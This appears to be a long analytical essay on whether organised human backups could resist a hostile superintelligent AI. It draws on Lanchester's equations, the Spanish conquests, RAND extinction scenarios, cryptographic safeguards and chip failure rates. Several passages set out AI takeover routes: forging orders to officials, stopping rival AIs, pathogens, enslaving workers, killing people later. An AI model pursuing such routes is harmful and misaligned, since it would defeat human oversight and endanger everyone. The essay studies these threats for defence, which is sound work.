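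These experiments are the best evidence that a very large gap in ability doesn't always decide a contest. But KataGo is an easy target in ways that a superintelligence wouldn't be. It doesn't learn during a match, and it can't detect that anyone is studying it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computing. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defence. A superintelligence could search for its own weaknesses and fix them, and a guardian that reads the ministries' mail might learn which weakness people were relying on. Pelrine could lose one game in 15 without serious harm, but the people using a backup might get only one attempt.

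### Numbers against quality

In a war, the weaker side's main advantage might be that there are more of them. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out during the First World War how numbers should trade against quality. Suppose that *A* fighters on one side face *B* on the other. Each fighter on the first side puts enemies out of action at a rate *a*, and each fighter on the second side does so at a rate *b*. The losses are then

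d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the fight. Each side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

Suppose 1,000 attackers, each 100 times as effective as a defender, fight 10,000 defenders. The attackers' strength is 100 × 1,000², and the defenders' is 1 × 10,000². Both come to 100 million, so a tenfold advantage in numbers exactly offsets a hundredfold advantage in effectiveness. If the defenders bring another 1,000 people, they win with about 4,600 left.

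The square law gives an absurdly comforting answer when applied to AI. The smaller AI population estimated earlier, from the computing used in a 2025 training run, was 1.6 million copies. Eight billion people outnumber them by 5,000 to one, so under the square law each copy would have to be 25 million times as effective as a person for the two sides to be evenly matched.

The law assumes that everybody on each side can fight everybody on the other from the start, but an attacker who chooses when and where to fight can avoid this. If the same 1,000 attackers meet the 10,000 defenders in ten separate groups of 1,000, each group has a strength of only one million. The attackers beat all ten and have about 949 fighters left. Splitting an army into *n* equal parts that fight one after another divides its total strength by *n*.

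If the defenders can't hit back at all, as with an engineered virus or an attacker whose machines they can't find, their rate *b* is zero and their numbers make no difference. Lanchester also described a case in which fighters can only meet one at a time. Strength is then quality times numbers, so it would take 100 times the numbers to offset 100 times the quality.

Defenders can benefit from choosing the time and place too. If people know which buildings an AI runs in, and it doesn't yet have many machines to guard them, they can concentrate their forces on those buildings. This is more likely with an entrenched guardian than with a rival. Either way, a backup whose members can communicate and act together is far more useful than the same number of people acting separately.

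The square law has a mixed record as a description of real battles, which involve terrain, retreats and surrenders. It also treats quality as a rate of killing, which leaves out much of what makes intelligence dangerous, such as the ability to persuade some defenders to change sides.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Just over two years later, he and his allies took the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, uses the two campaigns to argue that a small force can quickly conquer a much larger one without godlike technology. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about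 a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks that superior weapons don't fully explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also somewhat better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of this kind of conquest. If such a slight advantage was enough, an AI might not need to be a superintelligence to take over.

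The usual objection is that disease accounts for most of the conquistadors' success. Readers of the essay cited Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and Charles Mann's *1493*, which both give European diseases a large role in the conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés was well into his campaign, that it also killed Cortés's native allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading history books hadn't changed his overall view.

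His reply works better for Mexico than for Peru. Pizarro faced an empire already badly weakened by a devastating plague and a civil war. Even in Mexico, smallpox struck before the final assault on the capital, and it could have weakened the besieged city more than the army outside. An AI might create similar conditions by releasing a pathogen first, but its conquest would then be much weaker evidence of cunning.

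For a human backup, the role of allies matters more. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army. Many of the native warriors had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with AI by suggesting that we imagine a war between humans and other humans with AI advisers, after which the advisers somehow end up in charge.

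On that reading, the conquests are evidence against INDEPENDENCE, at least early on, because the Spaniards needed local people who could have refused. They also show the risk of relying on people to refuse. Cortés's allies didn't think of themselves as one side in a war between Europe and the Americas, and people today might not see a conflict with an AI that way either.

Pizarro and Cortés each took an emperor hostage. Inca forces near Pizarro held back, partly because they feared he would kill their ruler. In Mexico, holding the emperor eventually stopped working, and the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. That gave the city nearly a year before the final assault. A chain of command that doesn't depend on one person or one computer would therefore be a sensible part of a human backup.

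Failed expeditions are also easy to forget. Kokotajlo argues that he isn't picking unusual successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and four survivors reached Mexico City eight years later.

Everyone in these wars was human, so neither side had an advantage in intelligence. That makes the attackers' successes more alarming as precedents for AI, because a smarter attacker might do better with the same resources. But the Aztecs and Incas had never heard of Europeans before they arrived, whereas people building a guardian AI can at least plan for it to betray them.

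### Wars that the weaker side won

Three conquests are too few to show how often small forces win. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted 200 wars between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure before comparing the two, to allow for its commitments elsewhere. The weaker side won 28.5 per cent of the wars, and its share of victories rose over time.

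| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

The last figure comes from 43 wars, of which the weaker side won 22. With so few wars, chance alone could plausibly move the figure by about 15 percentage points in either direction, so it doesn't show that weaker sides now usually win. If the classification is right, the rise since the early nineteenth century is much too large to be chance.

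It isn't always obvious who has won a war. The full count includes the post-2000 wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the percentages add up only if both are counted as victories for the stronger side. The book's overview contrasts America's quick victory in Afghanistan with the Soviet Union's defeat there after a decade, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how the two sides' strategies interact. If both fight the same way, the stronger side usually wins because it has more resources. If the weaker side avoids that kind of fight, for example by using guerrillas against a conventional army, its chances are much better. The equivalent for a human backup would be to avoid contests of hacking and persuasion.

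But the AI might be the weaker side. Arreguín-Toft measures material power, and a rival AI running on stolen computing time would have almost none. His data would then suggest that humanity's enormous material advantage is less secure than it looks, particularly against an opponent very good at choosing a strategy. If an entrenched guardian already controlled the power stations, however, humans would be the weaker side.

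Even then, the guerrillas' record may not apply to a hostile AI. An article also called *How the Weak Win Wars* describes an older explanation by the political scientist Andrew Mack, who argued that the stronger side often loses because it has less at stake. The weaker side is fighting to survive, while the stronger one can go home when the war becomes too expensive or unpopular. A hostile AI would have no voters to answer to. If it expected people to build a rival, it would also have a reason to keep fighting as long as anyone who could build one was alive.

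## Physical limits on a superintelligent attacker

Cortés brought guns, and Leela starts each game with its remaining pieces on the board, but a hostile AI might not start with comparable resources. An entrenched guardian could use the power stations it already runs, while a rival that starts out as stolen software would have to build or acquire weapons. CONVERSION, the second premise, is that the attacker can turn intelligence into physical power before humans respond. Whether that is true depends on how long the physical work takes.

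### What thinking can't speed up

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Signals can't travel faster than light. Experiments on living things, economies or the weather happen in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. Building things takes time, energy and materials. The paper comes mostly from researchers at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build very capable AI.

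A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much such delays matter. If thinking makes up a share *f* of a project, and an AI thinks *s* times faster than people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose people would need ten years to develop a weapon, eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments and construction. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about seven hours. The project would still take two years, so the AI would finish only five times faster than people.

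But the AI might reduce the waiting by running experiments in parallel. A hundred week-long experiments would take almost two years if run one after another, but only five weeks in five batches of 20. The AI would then need 20 sets of equipment, and probably more people who might wonder what the experiments were for. Better reasoning could also make some of the experiments unnecessary, though nobody knows how many.

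Genewein and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem, and would do so at least ten times faster. At that speed, a decade of research by an entire field would take it a year or less. This assumption is part of their definition of superintelligence, so it isn't evidence that such a system is possible. Still, it suggests that even a very fast attacker might need months to develop something new. People could do a lot in those months, but only if they knew about the project.

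We also can't tell from these limits which particular feats are possible. Genewein and colleagues make this point about curing ageing and simulating a human brain, and it applies equally to weapons, since humans built the first nuclear weapons under the same laws of physics.

### Predicting chaotic systems

The argument against human backups also assumes that the AI would foresee people's actions. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, has looked for limits on foresight. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), he calculates how far ahead any intelligence could predict the path of a ball.

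His simplified pinball table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has radius *R*, and the gap between any two disks is at least *L*. If the ball's path is a distance *b* to one side of a disk's centre, the ball hits the disk at an angle *θ*, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*. A small error d*b* in the path therefore changes the angle by

d*θ* = d*b* / (*R* cos *θ*).

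The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is 2d*θ*. By the time it has travelled a distance *L* to the next disk, it is off course by

2*L* d*θ* = 2*L* d*b* / (*R* cos *θ*) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) d*b*.

Heninger uses disks with a radius of 2 cm and a gap of 5 cm, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough to turn a direct hit on a disk into a miss. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

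More precise measurements help surprisingly little. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Making the measurement a million times more precise adds only eight or nine more. In general, if errors grow at a rate *λ*, a prediction stays useful for a time of about

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/*δ*),

where *δ* is the initial error and Δ is the largest error that the predictor can tolerate. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, treats this finite horizon as a constraint on any algorithmic agent whose observations have limited precision.

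Weather behaves similarly. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Aysja Johnson write that weather simulations more than about ten days ahead do worse than guessing from past weather in the same place. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely for a long time. AI Impacts also gives a more basic argument against perfect prediction, which is that anyone who could track the individual atoms in a gas could use that knowledge to break the second law of thermodynamics.

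However, Heninger explains that expert pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that a superintelligence could do the same. It wouldn't need to predict everything in advance if it could keep watching and correcting its plan. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but stays upright if someone vibrates it fast enough. The same essay points out that if chaos ruled out effective planning, humans couldn't plan either. To prove that chaos protects us from an AI, someone would have to show that humans have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting.

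Nobody has shown that, so chaos is a weak reason to expect humans to win. But chaos does make an attack harder to leave unattended. An AI that has to keep correcting its plan must keep observing and sending instructions, which gives people more chances to notice it or cut its connections.

People can also make themselves less predictable. One reader of the essay suggested basing decisions on randomness that the attacker can't influence. Suppose an AI has tampered with one of a region's 20 substations, and a crew rolls a 20-sided die each week to decide which one to inspect. If an inspection would reveal the tampering, the crew has a 74 per cent chance of finding it within 26 weeks. Even a perfect understanding of every crew member wouldn't help the AI predict the die, although it might still avoid detection by bribing the inspector.

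### RAND's extinction scenarios

In May 2025, the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this, considering only whether an AI could kill everyone and not whether it would want to.

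RAND researchers examined whether an AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They found no plausible way for it to do so with nuclear weapons, even if it somehow launched every warhead in the world, but they couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens. Ordinary climate change wouldn't be enough, but they concluded that deliberately mass-producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them calling this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

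In all the scenarios, they thought the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it was too late
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four capabilities would fail. He describes each scenario as immensely challenging to carry out, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

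If researchers look for a way to kill everyone and don't find one, that is only slight evidence that a superintelligence would also fail, because it might think of methods they missed. The nuclear result is stronger because it rests on physical quantities, such as the number of warheads and the area of farmland, which don't depend on how clever the attacker is. But it covers only existing arsenals, and only one method at a time. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

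The pandemic scenario is the most relevant to human backups. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He says the main obstacle for the AI would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Communities with their own food, water and power could stay isolated for longer, so a backup would make extinction harder in this scenario.

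### Defeat without extinction

An AI might not need to kill many people to take control of humanity. Replying to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory objected that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to three technologies chosen by researchers much less intelligent than itself. More importantly, the Observatory argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's population of nine million. An AI that had taken control of humanity could kill everyone later, by any method and at any speed.

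A reader responded that RAND had deliberately asked about extinction and that the rebuttal was changing the subject. That is a fair defence of RAND's report, but it doesn't make the report evidence that humans would win. The difficulty of killing every human is evidence that a backup could survive, but it is very little evidence about whether a backup could win.

The Dutch example is also less hopeless than it first appears. The government had already left for London, where it continued the war in exile, and allies with their own factories and armies liberated the country five years later. People under a hostile AI's control might have similar help if the AI controlled only part of the world or if other AIs opposed it, but they would have none if it controlled the whole world unopposed.

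Preparation might also make people slower to surrender. A threat to cut off a city's water is more frightening if nobody there can run the pumps by hand. But manual pumps are little help against a threat to bomb the city, so people might still surrender to an AI with credible weapons.

### Defences built on physical limits

If some things are impossible for any attacker, defenders can try to rely on them. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, who also work at RAND, looked for fundamental limits that even a superintelligence couldn't overcome. In 2025, Vermeer and his colleague Chad Heitzenrater built on that work in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which hypothesises that limits on computation, information and the manipulation of matter could be the basis for practical defences.

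They don't claim that perfect protection is possible. As in ordinary security engineering, the aim is to make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect, so that people have time to react. Their example involves two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Alice and Bob have to add protections as AIvan becomes more capable:

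1. AIvan can find encryption keys stored on networked computers, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline.
2. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that an eavesdropper can pick up, even when it has no network connection. Alice and Bob surround their equipment with Faraday shielding, a conductive barrier that blocks radio waves.
3. A large quantum computer could break many of the codes that people use today. Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which rely on problems that experts believe are hard for quantum computers too.
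4. AIvan might discover new mathematics or even new physics. Alice and Bob therefore end up using a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers that they share in advance and use only once.

A one-time pad works even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 4, and the next digit on the pad is 9. She adds them, keeps only the last digit of the total, and sends 3. Bob subtracts 9 and recovers 4. AIvan sees the 3, but the message could have been any digit from 0 to 9, depending on a pad digit that he doesn't know. If *m* is the message and *c* is what Alice sends, then

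P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*).

AIvan therefore learns nothing about the message's contents by intercepting it. Being more intelligent wouldn't help him, because the signal doesn't contain the information he wants.

This holds only if the pad is random, secret and at least as long as the message, and if Alice and Bob never reuse it. People have failed to meet each of these conditions. In the 1940s, for example, Soviet agencies reused some of their pads, and American codebreakers read some of the messages. A one-time pad also doesn't show whether someone has changed a message. If AIvan guesses that Alice is sending 4, he can replace her encrypted 3 with a 5, and Bob will read 6. Alice and Bob would need a separate check against tampering, and AIvan could still cut the line or point a camera at Alice's desk.

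The crews in a human backup could use one-time pads on paper to exchange orders. They would have to generate the random numbers themselves, for instance with dice, since a pad made on the guardian's computers would be useless if the guardian turned hostile.

The pad is more secure than the post-quantum algorithms because it doesn't depend on any problem being hard. Nobody has proved that the problems behind those algorithms are hard. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-generated candidate refutations of a similar unproved assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. A correct refutation wouldn't necessarily break any encryption in use, but it would be a reason to trust other unproved assumptions less.

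Even a proof that a problem is hard to compute may offer little protection. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that such proofs mostly concern methods guaranteed to solve every instance of a problem. An attacker may need to solve only one instance, or find a good enough answer. For example, perfect play in a version of chess with boards of any size requires exponentially more computation as the board grows, but chess programs still beat every human. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that an AI could use more computing power, and that a small advantage in intelligence might bring disproportionately large gains.

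Limits on computation also hinder the defenders. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that strict containment is impossible in principle because it would require simulating a program that could itself run any other program, on input as complex as the state of the world. The argument rules out a perfect test of whether a superintelligence will do harm, but not disconnecting the machine without knowing the answer.

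### Persuading several people

The easiest way for AIvan to get Alice's message might be to ask her for it. Yudkowsky once played an imprisoned AI in a series of text conversations to test how well it could persuade its human guards to release it. Some agreed, and others refused.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to agree before anyone can bypass a safeguard. If an AI had a 10 per cent chance of persuading each official, and four officials decided independently, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of persuading them all. Each failed attempt could also alert the others.

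In practice, the four officials' decisions might not be independent. The AI might forge an order from the president that convinces all of them at once. If the forgery had a 5 per cent chance of working, the AI's overall chance of success would be at least 5 per cent, however many officials had to agree. The officials would be safer if they checked the order in different ways, for example by having one of them visit the president's office.

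Vermeer and Heitzenrater also propose splitting a secret between people. If the secret is a number *s*, a trusted person can draw a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at height *s*, then give each of three people a different point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off *s*, but a single point could lie on a line with any value of *s*. Real schemes use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, so that one point reveals nothing about the secret. The AI then has to persuade or rob at least two people to learn the secret.

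These arrangements can also prevent people from acting when they need to. If a control requires any three out of five people, an AI has to win over three of them to use it, but it also has to mislead or delay only three to block it. If all five have to agree, it can block the control by stopping just one. Requiring several people is therefore a good rule for launching a missile but riskier for an emergency power switch.

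### Are these defences realistic?

Humans have already broken many of the safeguards on RAND's list. The Stuxnet worm, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility whose control systems had no direct internet connection. It probably got in on removable drives that people carried inside. A superintelligence should be able to do at least as well. The ordinary software around a safeguard may be even weaker. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The system also drafted patches, so defenders can use the same ability to repair flaws, but someone still has to install the patches before an attacker strikes.

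Some safeguards are still stronger than others. Stuxnet reached computers that were disconnected from the internet because people carried infected drives to them. Spies have stolen one-time pads and exploited reused ones, but nobody has broken a properly used pad through cryptanalysis. In each case the attacker bypassed the limit, usually with human help. An AI would therefore look for careless people and badly run procedures, and it would have many to choose from.

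The time needed to install such defences may be a more serious problem. Power companies, laboratories and armies would have to replace equipment, train staff and test the result repeatedly, which could easily take years. If AI systems went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within months, most of the work would have to be finished before anyone was sure it was necessary. An entrenched guardian would make this even harder, since people might rely on it to design and inspect the defences.

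New science could also make the defences irrelevant. Alice and Bob can keep their message secret from an AI that has discovered new physics, but secrecy won't protect them if the discovery lets the AI build a weapon they can't defend against. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's example is strongest where the attacker needs a particular piece of information, and an attacker who wants to kill everyone may not need any secrets.

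### Winning with ordinary technology

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, tried to find out what people would think if new science were ruled out. In 2023, he asked his Twitter followers to imagine a hostile superintelligence loose on the internet. It was smarter and much faster than humans and could copy itself, but it couldn't improve its own design or invent fundamentally new technology.

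The AI had a simple plan to make money, pay or persuade people to work for it, prevent rival superintelligences from existing and gather power. If people noticed, they wouldn't shut down the internet. Its human allies would take control, and it would automate the infrastructure and kill everyone. Mowshowitz split this plan into ten steps and asked people about each one, telling them to assume the earlier steps had worked.

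Few respondents doubted that the AI could make money. They were most sceptical that it could stop rivals, with 43.7 per cent saying it would probably succeed and 48.6 per cent saying it would probably fail. For the plan as a whole, 34.1 per cent thought the AI would probably succeed and 49.1 per cent thought it would probably fail. About a third doubted that it would kill everyone even if it already controlled the future and had automated everything it needed.

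Mowshowitz found many of these answers baffling, since he thinks such an AI would almost certainly win. But the chances of each step multiply, as they do for the four premises. If a plan has ten steps and each is 90 per cent likely to succeed, the whole plan has only about a 35 per cent chance of working. Mowshowitz noticed, however, that the respondents weren't reasoning this way. Mostly the same 30 per cent of them rejected each of the later steps, which suggests that they didn't accept the scenario in the first place.

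These were informal polls of one writer's followers, so they are evidence of where people disagree but not of who would win. Mowshowitz agrees with the respondents that stopping rivals is the hardest step, and thinks the speed of the remaining steps hardly matters once an AI has done it. His view is a problem for anyone who takes comfort in slow experiments and construction, because delay helps only if people, or another AI, can do something useful in the meantime.

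### The dispute over nanotechnology

An AI that used only ordinary technology might win, but it would probably take long enough for a backup to make some difference. Yudkowsky's artificial bacteria would leave no time, but they depend on self-replicating nanotechnology.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in the 1980s. He proposed molecular machines called assemblers that would guide chemical reactions with atomic precision to build things, including copies of themselves. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible. He thought a machine placing atoms one by one would need fingers too fat to fit in the available space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he hadn't proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines inside living cells, don't need them. Smalley answered that those machines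 work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

They debated this publicly in 2003 without agreeing. Since then, researchers have built simpler molecular machines, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler that copies itself. Genewein and colleagues say it isn't certain that even a superintelligence could use nanobots to reshape matter arbitrarily.

Yudkowsky's example requires less than that, because living cells already copy themselves. Sceptics argue that evolution has had billions of years to search for better microbes, so a dramatically superior one probably isn't possible. But evolution never gave large animals machine guns, which would have benefited them, because it can reach only designs whose intermediate stages also survive. Invasive species show that existing organisms haven't filled every niche. These replies make it reasonable to think that an engineer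 could beat evolution somewhere, but they don't show that any particular machine would work.

If one did, growth might not slow it down much. *E. coli* bacteria can double in about 20 minutes in ideal conditions. Growing from a single cell of a trillionth of a gram to a million tonnes takes about 80 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time to reach a million tonnes |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 27 hours |
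| 1 day | 80 days |
| 1 month | 6 years and 8 months |

Bacteria never keep up their fastest growth rate for long, because they run out of food. A machine that had to get its energy and materials from sunlight and air would probably multiply more slowly than bacteria in a warm broth. Still, even a doubling time of a day would leave people less than three months.

Getting the first machine to work might take much longer. Suppose each attempt takes ten days, including ordering the molecules, mixing them and measuring the result. An AI that needed 30 attempts, each building on the last, would take 300 days, compared with ten if its first design worked. Yudkowsky assumes in his story that the AI can replace almost all of the trial and error with thought, which would put it close to the ten-day case.

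AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best evidence for this view. It can often predict in minutes a structure that might have taken researchers months or years to determine in a laboratory. However, it learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had measured over about half a century. No comparable collection of working artificial replicators exists. A superintelligence might manage without one by calculating from basic physics, but nobody knows how accurate such calculations could be for a machine this complicated.

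Mowshowitz complains that people who reject nanotechnology often conclude that there is nothing to worry about, when it is only one example of what a superintelligence might invent. He is right that ruling it out doesn't make people safe. But another method would make human backups useless only if it were just as fast and just as hard to notice. An AI without such a method would have to rely for a while on existing laboratories, factories and power stations, most of which are run by people.

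## How far an AI would depend on human labour

The third premise, INDEPENDENCE, is that the attacker needs nothing humans could withhold. No AI meets this condition today, because people mine the raw materials for chips, run the chip plants, replace broken servers and keep the power stations going. But this might change within a decade or so, and an AI that still needed workers might have little trouble finding them.

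### From the mine to the power station

To make the chips that run an AI, miners dig up high-purity quartz and many other minerals, factories make thin silicon wafers, and chip plants use lithography machines to print circuits on the wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of those chips. Both rely on many suppliers, which have suppliers of their own.

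Chip plants have automated much of their routine work, but people still keep the machines running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do) and Timothy B. Lee (a journalist who writes about AI) discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Much of what thousands of workers in Taiwan know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, isn't in the textbooks.

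The finished chips go into data centres. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines a supercomputer in Illinois with 1,168 GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI. Its engineers watch for errors, reboot machines that hang and replace GPUs that keep failing. One memory fault lasted 17 days during testing because nobody was monitoring the GPU closely enough to reset it. An AI could watch for errors and do most of the rebooting itself, but it would need a person or a capable robot to remove a dead GPU from its rack.

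The data centre also needs a constant supply of electricity, which requires fuel deliveries, maintenance crews and grid operators. AI can be difficult to supply. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes stopped or started together, causing swings in demand of tens of megawatts that stretched the limits of the power grid, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

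Lee adds that an AI would need people to climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to replace fibre-optic cables. These jobs are scattered around the world, so an AI couldn't gather all the workers it needs in one place. If it needs a mineral from Chile, somebody has to be at the mine there. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted them.

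### Why killing everyone now would backfire

In a post for AI Impacts, Heninger answers Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone drops dead at once by pointing out that both sides can lose a conflict. If this happened today, the power would go off and nobody would make new chips, so the AI would soon stop running too. He concludes that "murdering all humans is suicide" for the AI.

Heninger argues that even a superintelligence clever enough to work out how to run everything itself couldn't be confident of succeeding without practice, because knowing a trade takes more than capable hands. If it practised first, people would have a good chance of noticing, since it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors or running its own electricity grid than whether it is lying about its goals.

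The AI might instead persuade or enslave the people who already have the skills. Heninger accepts that this could work but thinks it would be much harder than winning over a few chosen accomplices, because the AI would need workers all over the world.

Heninger's argument also assumes that the AI cares about surviving. An AI with no long-term goals might destroy itself along with everybody else, as some murderers do, although he thinks it would also have less reason to seize power. An AI that did want to survive could still misjudge how much it needed people.

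Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, agreed in a comment that the AI would need people for more than zero days. But he complained that Heninger's post doesn't help anyone estimate how many days, because Heninger never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. The criticism is fair, because Heninger gives good reason not to expect an AI to kill everyone immediately, but much less reason to rule out a plan that takes five years and kills everyone at the end.

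His argument doesn't offer much support for human backups either. The people whose deaths would doom the AI are mostly those who already work at power stations and chip plants. The AI's dependence on them would protect humanity even if nobody had prepared a backup.

### How quickly the chips would fail

Failure counts from large training clusters give a rough idea of how long an AI would last if it still had electricity and cooling but nobody could replace its chips.

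Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Over 54 days, unexpected problems interrupted the training 419 times. Meta put 148 of the interruptions down to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had permanently destroyed a GPU, the yearly loss rate would be

*λ* = (220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 0.091,

or about nine GPUs in every hundred. If the rate stayed constant and the AI began with *N*₀ working GPUs, the number left after *t* years would be

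*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^(−*λt*).

The AI would then have 91 per cent of its GPUs after one year, 76 per cent after three and 64 per cent after five.

This probably overstates the losses, because many faults do no lasting damage. According to *Leto* (2026), which describes a system for restarting interrupted training, ByteDance resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large jobs just by restarting on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73 per cent. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 older GPUs. Only eight required a new part, and only one of those parts was a GPU.

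Newer machines show a similar pattern. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Ten of the failures came with error codes for which Nvidia recommends a restart, a reset or a reboot. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job. If a few bad machines cause most of the problems, the rest should last longer than a constant failure rate implies.

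Other sources give higher failure rates, which is worse for the AI. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for an H100, or about 17.5 per cent a year. Meta's data give a similar rate if we count all 419 interruptions, including those caused by software bugs and bad network cables. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, where many of the failures required repairs by the vendor.

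| Failures treated as permanent | Rate | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 older GPUs, all replaced parts | 6.25% a year | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| Meta's cluster, GPU and memory faults | 9.1% a year | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| One failure per 50,000 hours | 17.5% a year | 84% | 59% | 42% |
| IBM, lower figure | 2% a month | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| IBM, higher figure | 5% a month | 54% | 16% | 5% |

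Failures could also speed up as the chips age, since Heninger puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. But on most of these assumptions, the AI would still have a large share of its computing power after three years. It could also keep some of its chips switched off as spares.

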